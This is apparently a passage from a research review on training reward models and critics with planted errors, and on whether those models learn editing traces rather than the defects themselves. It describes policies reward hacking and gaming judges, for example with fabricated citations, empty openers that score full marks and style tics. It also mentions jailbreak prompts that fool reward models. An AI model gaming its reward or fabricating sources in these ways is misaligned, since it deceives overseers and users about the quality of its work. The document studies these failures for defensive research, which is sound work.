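The method can plant only errors that fit its templates, and some errors fit many more templates than others. Chi and Wang therefore reduced the share of the most frequent types, but three confusions between "and", "or" and "exclusive or" still make up 54% of the 20,000 training examples. The rarest type makes up 2.9%. Chi and Wang don't report how much the rebalancing helped, and they acknowledge that the templates may not cover the errors language models make in open-ended reasoning.

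The main test used natural errors. An untrained model wrote eight answers to each question in seven sets of reasoning problems, and the process reward model chose the answer whose lowest step score was highest.

| Model choosing among eight answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained model | 0.528 | 0.567 |
| The best comparison model trained on other data | 0.575 | 0.610 |
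| The reward model trained on constructed errors | 0.591 | 0.615 |

Since nobody had edited the eight answers, the improvement over the untrained models must come from something other than traces of this editing procedure. But the advantage over the comparison models is small. Taking the most common of the eight answers, another strong method, averaged 0.540 for Qwen2.5, well below the reward model. For Llama-3.1, Chi and Wang give its average as 0.574, but the seven scores they list average 0.609, which would put it ahead of the reward model.

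They also tested transfer from logic to mathematics with ProcessBench, in which a model must find the first error in a solution. Missed errors and false alarms both lower the F1 score, which was 4.1 out of 100 for untrained Llama-3.1. It rose to 10.0 after training on 5,000 constructed examples and to 19.2 after 20,000. More constructed data helped on a new subject, but the model still failed on most of the problems.

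### CriticGPT and bugs inserted by people

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI used people instead of programs to plant errors. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. The reward model therefore scored critiques of the faulty code, not the code itself.

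The contractors had to confirm that an existing critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also looked for traces of editing by training classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers struggled, which suggests that there was no obvious trace, but accuracy rose steadily with classifier size. The larger classifiers may have been detecting the bugs themselves, or signs of editing that the smaller ones missed.

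OpenAI then tested CriticGPT on bugs that contractors had inserted and on natural bugs that earlier reviewers had found in ChatGPT's code. On inserted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The figure for natural bugs is 63%, but OpenAI's accounts of what it measures conflict. The paper describes it as a preference over human critiques, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes it as a preference over ChatGPT's critiques.

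On either reading, the difference between 80% and 63% doesn't measure how much skill failed to carry over. A person had already caught each of the natural bugs, so they were easier for people to spot, which would have made the human critiques better.

Two other comparisons provide better evidence. McAleese and colleagues gave a version of ChatGPT about as much training as CriticGPT, but on ordinary ChatGPT data. On natural bugs, CriticGPT found more problems than this version and reported fewer false ones. They also trained critics without any inserted bugs, and these did much worse in automated tests on both inserted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect the labels caused this, because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to.

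CriticGPT also found faults outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, human reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

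Despite these results, McAleese and colleagues list the difference between inserted and natural bugs as a key limitation. When OpenAI later described a newer code reviewer, it wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment.

### When planted errors beat natural ones

Natural errors are useful for training only if someone can label them correctly. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for AI agents that operate phones, websites and desktop computers. The critic judges whether the agent's next action is correct, given the task, the previous steps and a screenshot.

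The researchers started with records of successful tasks and used rules to turn correct actions into wrong ones. They based the rules on four failures that they had observed in agents:

- missing a small change on the screen, and so clicking again or typing too early
- failing to go back after reaching the wrong page
- stopping too early or too late
- choosing the wrong button or field

As an alternative to constructed errors, they had GPT-4o pick out wrong actions, as earlier projects had done. They trained one critic on 50,000 correct actions and 50,000 constructed errors, and another on 50,000 correct actions and 50,000 errors picked out by GPT-4o. They tested both critics on 738 actions that an agent had proposed and human experts had labelled.

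| Training | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 58.3% | 66.2 |
| Errors that GPT-4o picked out | 55.4% | 67.3 |
| Constructed errors | 60.0% | 69.4 |

The researchers blame noise in GPT-4o's labels, and another of their results supports this explanation. GPT-4o agreed with the human experts on only 62% of the 738 actions, so many of the "errors" it picked out for training were probably correct actions. The comparison is therefore between constructed errors with clean labels and natural errors with poor ones. It doesn't show that constructed errors would still beat natural ones if the natural ones were labeled well.

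The differences are also modest. The critic trained on constructed errors judged 34 more actions correctly than the one trained on GPT-4o's choices, but only 13 more than the untrained model. Training on all 310,000 examples raised accuracy to 63.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 68.0%. The critic was built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also produced the test actions, so it had to recognise the kinds of mistakes its own starting model makes.

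### Detectors tested on unfamiliar sources

The studies so far each rely on one way of producing errors. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined data from many projects to test detectors of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a test or scoring rule without doing the intended task. In most of the sources, someone had told the model to cheat, much as developers tell an editing model to insert a defect. In the Countdown-Code source, the model cheated without being told to.

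The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B to label transcripts as hacking or clean, leaving out one source at a time and testing the detector on that source. The scores below are AUCs, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Source left out of training | How the hacking arose | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | Without instruction | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| MALT | Both ways | 0.881 | 0.937 |
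| Matonski | On instruction | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| Jozdien | On instruction | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| TRACE | On instruction | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| School of Reward Hacks | On instruction | 0.869 | 0.729 |

The average rose from 0.859 to 0.895. The detector still recognised uninstructed hacking after training mainly on the instructed kind, although Countdown-Code was easy to begin with. The largest failure was between sources that both contained instructed hacking, so the instruction to cheat was not the main obstacle. The sources also differ in task, length, format and labelling, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

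When the researchers trained the detector on all six sources and tested it on new prompts from the same six, it scored 0.997, so a conventional test like this would have missed the failure.

Changing the response format had an even larger effect. Each detector did worse than the untrained model on the format it wasn't trained on. The detector trained on multiple-choice answers scored 0.999 on new ones but 0.492 on open-ended transcripts, where the untrained model scored 0.783. The detector trained on open-ended transcripts scored 0.445 on multiple-choice answers, down from 0.587 before training.

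### What separates the successes from the failures

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Wu and colleagues compared models' performance on planted and natural errors and found a large gap. Chi and Wang, like the OS-Oracle researchers, compared a trained model with an untrained one and found an improvement on natural errors. The same model can show both the gap and the improvement. The models in the self-correction study showed no ability to correct themselves before training on planted errors, so Qwen2.5's 78% recognition of natural multiplication errors is also an improvement. The video reward models in IsoVRBench showed the same combination, with near-perfect scores on familiar edits and smaller gains on human judgements.

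Label quality explains much of the rest. The bug study took its 626 real misuses from developers' corrections, and they greatly improved a detector already trained on 147,000 artificial ones. GPT-4o's 50,000 natural errors in OS-Oracle lowered accuracy. Planted errors did best when the alternative was unreliable labels, as with CriticGPT, and worst when researchers had reliable natural examples.

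How researchers chose the errors probably matters too, but matching the type of error isn't enough. Wu and colleagues' program could reproduce nearly all of the natural multiplication errors, yet what models learned from its errors still carried over poorly to natural ones. OpenAI's contractors instead looked for bugs that an existing critic would sometimes miss. Such bugs are more likely to seem plausible to the model being trained, as its own mistakes do. No one has tested this explanation directly, and CriticGPT was also far larger than the models in the self-correction study.

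The citation example combines these features unfavourably. The labels are reliable, but the editing model invents authors and years without any check on whether they are plausible to the reward model. By contrast, the policy assigned a high probability to its invented trial in Bristol, and a reward model built from the same pretrained model may well do the same.

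## What happens to a policy's exploits when it is optimised against such a reward model?

The policy's answers never pass through the editing model, so its fabricated citations lack the brackets at the end of the paragraph. A reward model that relies on those brackets penalises the policy's fabricated citations far less than those planted by the editing model.

In the worked example, the best weights were 3.89 for the trace cue and 0.85 for the defect cue. Suppose the old reward model gives 1.0 extra for any citation, and the developers add the new reward model's score to the old one's. The table compares each kind of answer with the same answer without a citation.

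| Answer | Old bonus | Trace cue | Defect cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing model's fabrication, in brackets | +1.0 | −3.89 | −0.85 | −3.74 |
| Policy's fabrication, defect cue right | +1.0 | 0 | −0.85 | +0.15 |
| Policy's fabrication, defect cue wrong | +1.0 | 0 | +0.85 | +1.85 |

A planted fabrication loses 4.74 points, far more than the 1-point bonus for including a citation. The invented trial in Bristol loses only 0.85, so it still scores 0.15 points higher than an honest answer without a citation. The defect cue was wrong in 30% of pairs, and a fabrication plausible enough to cause that error scores 1.85 points higher than the honest answer.

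### Optimisation favours the most plausible fabrications

Suppose 20% of the policy's answers contain a fabrication, the rest have no citation, and nothing else affects the score. Best-of-$n$ selection then picks a fabrication whenever at least one of the $n$ answers contains one. The probability of this is $1 - 0.8^n$, or 59% for 4 answers and 97% for 16. The old reward model would give the same figures, because a lead of 0.15 ranks a fabrication first just as the old lead of 1.0 did. With 16 answers, 63% of the selected ones contain a fabrication that the defect cue misclassified.

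Real answers also differ in other ways, so the size of the lead matters. If those differences shift the gap between two answers by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1 point, a fabricated answer beats an honest one 84% of the time under the old reward model and 68% with the new one added. The defect cue helps, but selection still makes fabrications more common than in the policy's own output.

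Reinforcement learning pushes in the same direction. With the Kullback-Leibler penalty described earlier, the policy with the highest possible total is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Ackermann and colleagues used a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.05. At that strength, a reward lead of 0.15 multiplies the odds of an answer by $e^3$, or about 20. Even if the defect cue detected every fabrication, the share of fabrications would rise from 20% to 83%. The cue misses some, and these have a lead of 1.85, so the optimal policy would write almost nothing but them. Training usually stops well short of that optimum, but it moves the policy towards it.

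With a smaller bonus of 0.5, fabrications that the defect cue detects score 0.35 below an honest answer, but those it misclassifies still score 1.35 above it. Training would then reinforce the convincing fabrications while removing the clumsy ones.

### Honest answers in the editing model's style

The same weights imply two further effects, which are inferences and not experimental results.

An honest answer that ends a paragraph with a genuine citation in brackets loses 3.89 points for the format. If the defect cue does not penalise it, its total is −2.89, which is 3.04 points below the score for the invented trial in Bristol. Training on these scores would discourage the policy from citing real work in a standard academic format.

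The policy can also gain 3.89 points by moving a citation from the end of a paragraph into a sentence, whether or not the cited work exists. This would raise the reward sharply without helping the reader.

Style changes of this sort do occur with ordinary reward models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write a counsellor's replies, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The reward kept rising, but the policy's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 on a scale of 1 to 6 and ended at 3.37. When a policy was trained to write short stories, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt. These cases show that a policy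 will adopt a rewarded style, but both reward models had learned from human preferences, so they don't show that an editing trace can cause such a change.

### Blocking a version that the policy rarely writes

A penalty on bracketed fabrications would matter if the policy wrote them often. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested how much an exploit's frequency matters. They trained a small language model on maths problems, using other language models to judge its answers against the correct ones. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:".

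For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers measured how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates together and then by 256, the number of answers in a training step, to get the pattern's exposure, which is its expected number of rewards per step. The patterns were naturally too rare to become common during training, so they first fine-tuned the policy on data that contained them.

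A policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but it was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6.

The researchers then repeated four runs with one pattern blocked by a rule. In two, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the policy had been exploiting a different pattern and did so again. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that had spread first. Another pattern took its place, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

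Training on the edited citations resembles the first kind of block. The reward model learns to reject bracketed fabrications, which the policy hardly ever writes, but it catches the policy's usual fabrications about as often as before. The comparison is loose because these judges accept or reject an answer instead of scoring it, and because the study used a single policy with 1.5 billion parameters.

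### Near-perfect scores with almost no correct answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied two families of process reward models for maths, Skywork and Qwen. They first had GPT-4o alter existing solutions or their questions, and measured how much the reward models' scores, which run from 0 to 1, changed.

| Change | Qwen, 7B | Skywork, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
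| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Skywork hardly reacted to false assumptions. Qwen reacted strongly on average, but its scores for many of the corrupted solutions barely moved.

The researchers trained a small policy on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, with a process reward model as the only reward. With the 1.5B version of Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had come to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

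These runs show that the reward can rise almost to its maximum without any progress on the task. Accuracy was close to zero throughout, so they don't show a capable policy getting worse.

To find out what had raised the Skywork reward, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had scored 0.246, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain. Off-target changes may have caused some of the drop, as with any single rewrite. But rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02, so most of the drop probably comes from a style the policy learned.

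The conference summary of *Reward Under Attack* describes current graders as closer to fluency detectors than to reasoning checkers. This description fits Skywork better than Qwen, which penalised most of the planted false assumptions. But Qwen also gave full marks to a sentence with no mathematics in it, so penalising planted errors did not protect it against an answer that avoided errors by making no claims.

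None of this shows that editing traces were the cause, because the researchers tested process reward models trained by others and didn't vary the training data.

### Reward models lose accuracy as the policy changes

Even a reward model trained on unedited data can fail on the policy's later answers because of the distribution shift described earlier. Ackermann and colleagues show that collecting more answers from the initial policy $\pi_1$ doesn't solve the problem. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the parameters that work best on those answers are generally not the best for answers from a later policy $\pi_t$.

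In one toy task, an action is a point on a plane and the reward model is a tiny neural network. The reward model ranked pairs of points from the initial policy accurately, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved. The true reward rose at first and then fell.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old pairs and give more weight to those that the current policy is more likely to write. The weight of a pair is

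$$w = \frac{\pi_t(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_t(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_1(y^- \mid x)}$$

In a summarisation task, a larger reward model stood in for human judges. It preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% after training with two rounds of correction.

The weighting itself may account for only a small part of the improvement. To keep training stable, the researchers raised each weight to the power of 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times more likely counted only 1.4% more. They also changed the Kullback-Leibler penalty to measure distance from a recent policy instead of the initial one. In a separate comparison with one run per method, that change alone raised the figure from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

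Corrupted responses would be harder to correct in this way. The formula requires the probability that the original author would write each response, and here the author is an editing model working from an instruction and an existing answer. Even with that probability, reweighting only changes how much each existing pair counts, so it cannot teach the reward model to recognise a fabrication worked into a sentence if no pair contains one.

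### Measuring the error on the policy's own answers

Developers can see this kind of failure during training if they know the true quality of the answers that the policy is writing. If $q$ is true quality on the same scale as the reward, the average error at step $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\big[r(x,y) - q(x,y)\big]$$

In November 2026, Agnihotri and Kapoor measured this in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, using a judge built by their employer, FuturixAI. The judge is a language model with an added output layer that estimates the probability that a maths answer is correct, without seeing the reference answer. They used that probability as the reward for training a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps. A program also checked all 25,600 of the policy's answers against the answer key, but the results did not affect training.

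The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout the run, so there was no sign of the policy exploiting the judge. The judge's calibration error, the typical gap between a stated probability and the share of answers given that probability that are correct, was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge built on the same language model without the added layer. The policy's accuracy on a separate set of maths problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about as much as when the answer key supplied the reward.

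The judge's probabilities were less accurate when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy usually failed. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. They had adjusted the judge's probabilities on answers of mixed difficulty, and the adjustment didn't carry over to a set where most answers were wrong.

An average over all answers can also hide an exploit. If 5% of answers contain a fabricated citation, and the reward model scores those answers 1.0 too high and the rest correctly, the average error is only 0.05. Developers concerned with a particular exploit need to record how often it occurs and measure the error on those answers separately.

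### The closest experiments to a direct test

A direct test would train a reward model on corrupted responses, optimise a policy against it, and count how often the targeted exploit appears before and after. A short literature search found no study that did all of this. Some of the studies described earlier did optimise policies, but their results concern the outputs as a whole rather than the targeted exploit. RewardMATH scores tracked overoptimisation, raters slightly preferred videos from a generator trained with IsoVRM-Q2, and Srivastava and colleagues used Crome for best-of-$n$ selection.

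**Cooper comes closest to answering this question, and its result is encouraging.** Hong and colleagues found that a policy exploited their reward model when it was frozen. When they updated the reward model at every training step on their pairs of correct and corrupted solutions, the reward stayed around 0.5. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Policy | Untrained | Frozen reward model | Reward model updated on corrupted solutions |
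|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.5% | 24.8% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.6% | 29.2% | 58.0% |

(The Qwen averages come from the five scores that Hong and colleagues list. Their own averages are 54.9% for the untrained policy and 38.9% for the frozen reward model.)

Corrupted solutions can therefore protect a policy, at least under favourable conditions. This reward model is given the reference answer, so it can detect a wrong final answer much more easily than a fabricated trial. The same language model also served as the initial policy and corrupted the solutions, which should leave a weaker generator fingerprint. Hong and colleagues did not count how often the policy used any particular exploit, so the results don't show whether it stopped using the original one or used it less.

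A judge can also learn from synthetic bad answers that don't resemble the exploits it will face. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run that collapsed because the judge accepted empty openings such as "Solution". They took 20,000 model-written answers, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. They tested the new judge on ten empty responses that were not in the added data, including single punctuation marks. It accepted them 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case, compared with 1.1% and 11.5% for a judge trained only on the ordinary examples.

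Cutting an answer short here leaves an obvious trace, the missing solution, which is also the target defect. A judge that learned this trace would therefore have learned to detect the defect. Brackets around a citation have no such connection to whether the cited work exists. The main experiments also measured only the judge's errors, not what a policy does when trained against the improved judge.

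Baldo and colleagues trained a second policy, but they retrained the reward model without using corrupted responses. They added about 15,000 new pairs to about 30,000 original ones. In each new pair, the worse reply came from the first policy and showed at least one of the habits that the reward model had encouraged. The reward model's test accuracy barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. The second policy's benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

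The habits that appeared this time were mostly different, which suggests that the retraining suppressed many of the original ones. The policy still found new exploits even though the defects were natural and had no editing trace. A policy's failure after training on corrupted responses therefore does not by itself show that the trace is to blame.

### What a direct test would need

The experiment should start with a policy that already fabricates citations and a reward model that gives it higher scores for doing so. The researchers would then train three new reward models from the same starting point, on the same number of pairs. The first would be trained on no pairs about citations, the second on pairs from the editing model, and the third on pairs with fabrications that the policy wrote itself. The third would show how much any set of pairs could achieve without an editing trace.

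The experiment would optimise fresh copies of the policy against each reward model, in several runs, and compare the policies at the same distance from their starting point. Otherwise a policy might fabricate less only because it had changed less.

Someone also has to count fabrications without relying on either the reward model or the editing model. For citations, a program could look up each work in a bibliographic database, and a person could check any it can't find. With 1,000 answers per policy, a fabrication rate of 20% would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

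The count should separate fabricated citations from genuine ones, and bracketed citations from those within sentences. If the reward model learned the trace, bracketed citations should become rarer whether or not they are genuine, while fabricated citations within sentences remain common. If it learned the defect, fabricated citations should become rarer in both formats and genuine ones should remain.

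## How can one test whether a trained reward model relies on the trace?

If the citation reward model ranks 98% of held-out pairs correctly, it could be the trace-following model from the worked example, which relies on brackets at the end of a paragraph and has only a weak cue for fabrication. It could also be a much better model that recognises nonexistent works in 98% of pairs, whatever their format. Five tests can distinguish the two models without retraining. They require the reward model's scores, the editing model with its original instructions, and some answers from the policy.

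| Test | Trace-following model | Fabrication-detecting model | Published precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless edit: the editing model adds a genuine citation | Score falls almost as far as for a fabricated one | Score barely changes | Yes, for image-text models |
| Repair: the editing model replaces the policy's fabricated citation with a genuine one | Ranks about 2% of pairs correctly | About 98% | Partial, for bug detectors and reward models |
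| New editor: the fabricated citations come from another model or template | At most 70% | About 98% | Yes, for bug detectors and image-text models |
| Edit classifier: look at the pairs in which a detector of editing is wrong | 0% | About 98% | No |
| Policy sample: people label the policy's own answers | At most 70% | About 98%, if natural fabrications are no harder to detect | Yes, for several kinds of model |

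The full repair test and the comparison with an edit classifier are therefore proposals.

### Harmless edits

The developers give the editing model the same clean answers and almost the same instructions as before, but have it insert a genuine citation that they supply. If $y$ is the original answer, $y^h$ the harmlessly edited one and $y^c$ the corrupted one, the useful quantity is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)-r(x,y^h)]}{\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)-r(x,y^c)]}$$

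If $\rho$ is near 0, editing alone barely lowers the score, and if it is near 1, the defect lowers the score little further than editing alone does. In the worked example, the trace lowers the score by 3.89 in 98% of edits and raises it by the same amount in 2%, so it lowers the score by 3.73 on average. The fabrication lowers it by only another 0.34, so $\rho$ is 3.73/4.07, or 0.92.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a test that takes less work: append set phrases to responses and check whether the ranking changes. This works only for traces that someone already suspects, while running the whole editing model also covers traces nobody has noticed.

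This test can give a value of $\rho$ that is too low or too high. An editing model may write differently when told to introduce an error, so the harmless edits lack the trace and $\rho$ is too low. If a supposedly harmless edit makes the answer worse, for example by adding an unneeded citation, $\rho$ is too high. Human ratings of the same pairs can detect this second problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared preference models with human ratings on pairs that differed in one stylistic feature, and found that the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

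### Image-text models that marked down true captions

*The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) contains the fullest version of the harmless-edit test. Kamath and colleagues studied CLIP models that other researchers had fine-tuned on corrupted captions. Earlier benchmarks measured only whether such a model scored the true caption above a false one. Kamath and colleagues added a second true caption with different wording.

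For 27,443 images, the false and reworded captions each replace a word in the original. "Fabric on black table" becomes "fabric on white table" in the false caption and "fabric on ebony table" in the reworded one. Captions for another 28,748 images swap phrases instead. For example, "the black cat and the carpeted floor" becomes "the carpeted floor and the black cat", which is still true. The table shows the average scores for the word replacements and the $\rho$ calculated from them.

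| Model | Original caption | False caption | Reworded true caption | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.234 | 0.226 | 0.229 | 0.6 |
| DAC-LLM, fine-tuned with false captions | 0.160 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 1.1 |
| CLIP fine-tuned with false and reworded captions | 0.232 | 0.220 | 0.231 | 0.1 |

DAC-LLM lowered its score slightly more for a harmless change than for one that made the caption false. Ordinary CLIP also has a $\rho$ well above zero, although its scores hardly differ. Developers should therefore compare $\rho$ with the $\rho$ of a reward model that was never trained on the corrupted responses.

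Kamath and colleagues also counted correct rankings. In the next table, the first column of figures is the share of images for which the original caption outscored the false one, and the second is the share for which both true captions did. Brittleness is the share for which the false caption scored between the two true ones.

| Model (replacements) | Original beats false | Both true captions beat false | Brittleness |
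|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| CREPE-Replace, fine-tuned with false captions | 73.7% | 53.9% | 23.9% |
| SVLC, fine-tuned with false captions | 76.6% | 44.5% | 39.9% |
| DAC-LLM, fine-tuned with false captions | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| Kamath and colleagues, false captions only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% |
| Kamath and colleagues, false and reworded captions | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% |
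| People | 97% | 97% | 0% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

DAC-LLM beat CLIP by 26 points on the usual measure but by 2 on the stricter one. Across the seven fine-tuned models from earlier work, adding the reworded caption lowered scores by an average of 24.4 points for replacements and 12.5 for swaps, compared with 14.9 and 10.9 for CLIP.

Kamath and colleagues offer an explanation that applies equally to reward models. Every altered caption in training was false, so a model could succeed by detecting alterations without learning which ones change the meaning.

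The evidence that models rely on the trace is strong for some models and weak for others. Brittleness rose in 10 of the 14 comparisons with CLIP and fell in the other four. The replacements used less common words such as "ebony" and "chestnut", which a fine-tuned model might score lower simply because they are rare. Swaps avoid that problem because the reworded caption contains the same words, but the effect was smaller with them. The two models fine-tuned on shuffled or swapped words had a brittleness of about 26%, compared with 21.7% for CLIP.

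Adding harmless edits to the training data made CLIP less brittle. Kamath and colleagues had a language model reword 591,753 captions without changing their meaning, then trained CLIP on these, the originals and an equal number of false captions. Compared with a model trained on only the originals and false captions, accuracy fell by about 5 points by the usual measure but rose from 55.7% to 58.0% by the stricter measure, and brittleness fell from 21.0% to 16.9%. For swaps, accuracy by the stricter measure rose only from 60.5% to 61.1%. Training on reworded captions without any false ones gave 49.8% on replacements, because the model learned that alterations never matter. Reward models can be trained on harmless edits in the same way, using tie pairs.

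### Reward models under harmless changes

Reward models are fragile too. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to the pairs in RewardBench and tested ten leading reward models. Seven score each response separately, and three compare the two directly. Most of the transformations change the prompt or treat both responses alike, and none should change which response is better. The table shows two of the models, including the Self-Taught Evaluator, the judge described earlier that learned from answers to altered questions.

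| Transformation | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Self-Taught Evaluator, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Put spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 88% |
| Substitute a random letter in 30% of words | 91% → 85% | 91% → 84% |
| Convert the text to speech and back | 91% → 77% | 91% → 81% |
| Replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 91% → 59% |
| Add "# bad" to every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 98% → 94% |
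| Add "# bad" to the correct program and "# good" to the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 98% → 63% |
| Add a "jailbreak" prompt that asks for an amoral character | 91% → 90% | 91% → 8% |

With the misleading comments, eight of the ten reward models fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Most had hardly reacted when both programs carried the same comment, so the difference between the comments must have outweighed the difference between the programs. Less contrived changes also mattered. The Skywork model lost 16 points after a paraphrase by another language model. Of the seven separate scorers, the one that scored highest on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations.

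These falls would be expected if the reward models relied on surface features, including editing traces, that the transformations removed or reversed. But a reward model might also fail on lookalike letters because it has rarely seen them. Wu and colleagues did not use the editing models that had produced the reward models' training data, so their results can't identify a trace from that editing. The Self-Taught Evaluator, which had trained on constructed pairs, did not stand out as generally more fragile. It had the highest accuracy of the ten with misleading comments, although it failed badly on two jailbreaks.

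A robust result would not rule out reliance on the trace either, because a generator's fingerprint can survive paraphrasing. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. On code and maths, its average drop under the transformations shrank from 20.7 points to 15.8, although its training data did not focus on either subject. The model became less sensitive to wording without being trained specifically on the errors in those pairs.

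### Repairing a natural defect

In the corrupted pairs, the trace and the defect are always in the same response. A repair separates them. The developers take the policy's answer citing the invented trial in Bristol and have the editing model, using its usual format, replace that citation with a genuine one. The defect is then only in the original answer and the trace only in the repaired one.

A reward model that detects fabrication should score the repaired answer higher. The trace-following model penalises the brackets far more than the fabrication, so it scores the repaired answer lower. A reward model that merely failed to notice the defect would be about 50% accurate, so accuracy far below 50% is much more informative than a modest fall.

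Research on bug detectors offers a partial precedent. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) collected 13,100 functions labelled as having a security flaw, along with the versions programmers had fixed. Six detectors trained on ordinary data averaged below 50% at telling the two apart, although such detectors reach up to 70% on standard tests. The labels were noisy, and the researchers confirmed a flaw in only 68 of 100 sampled functions labelled as flawed. More importantly, programmers wrote the fixes, so the comparison shows that the detectors missed the flaws but not that they had learned an editing trace. According to *PatchCon* (2026), most detectors still aren't tested this way.

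The nearest precedent for reward models is another transformation in reWordBench. In RewardBench's maths pairs, every correct solution had its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one had it under an "Answer" heading. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats. Nine of the ten reward models lost accuracy, and the Skywork model in the table fell from 95% to 73%. The formats clearly affected the scores, but no reward model fell below 50%, so formatting rarely outweighed everything else. The swap reversed a known formatting difference and left the errors in place, whereas in a full repair test the original editing model would fix a natural defect.

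That test works only if the repair leaves the same trace as the damage. If the editing model only deletes the citation, it may leave no trace. Removing an attribute cleanly can also be harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model judge gave direct rewrites 9.38 out of 10 when they added an attribute and 7.97 when they removed one. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) warns that a code repair can pass its tests and still change unrelated behaviour. If a repair also improves the prose, a reward model that relies on the trace might still score the repaired answer higher.

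A second repair, made by a program, would help isolate the trace. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) used rules to remove one behaviour at a time, such as disclaimers or repetition, and left the rest of the text unchanged. In the citation example, a program could swap the same genuine citation into the existing sentence. If the reward model gave that version a high score and the editing model's version a low one, the reason would have to be something in how the editing model wrote it.

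### Changing the editor or the template

The developers can also have a different model plant the fabrications, or have the same model put them inside sentences instead of in brackets. It is best to make these changes separately, because the new format tests for reliance on the brackets, and a new editing model that keeps the brackets tests for reliance on the old model's vocabulary.

The caption and reward-hacking studies described earlier showed large losses when the source of the errors changed. Risse and Böhme tested transfer more systematically with 11 changes to code that don't affect its security, such as renaming a function or adding a comment. Making these changes only in the test data lowered the vulnerability detectors' accuracy by an average of 2.5 points. Training on the same change restored 69% of the loss, but training on a different change made the loss about 30% larger. The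 detectors had adapted to the particular change without learning to ignore irrelevant changes in general. Unlike an editing trace, however, these changes did not predict the label.

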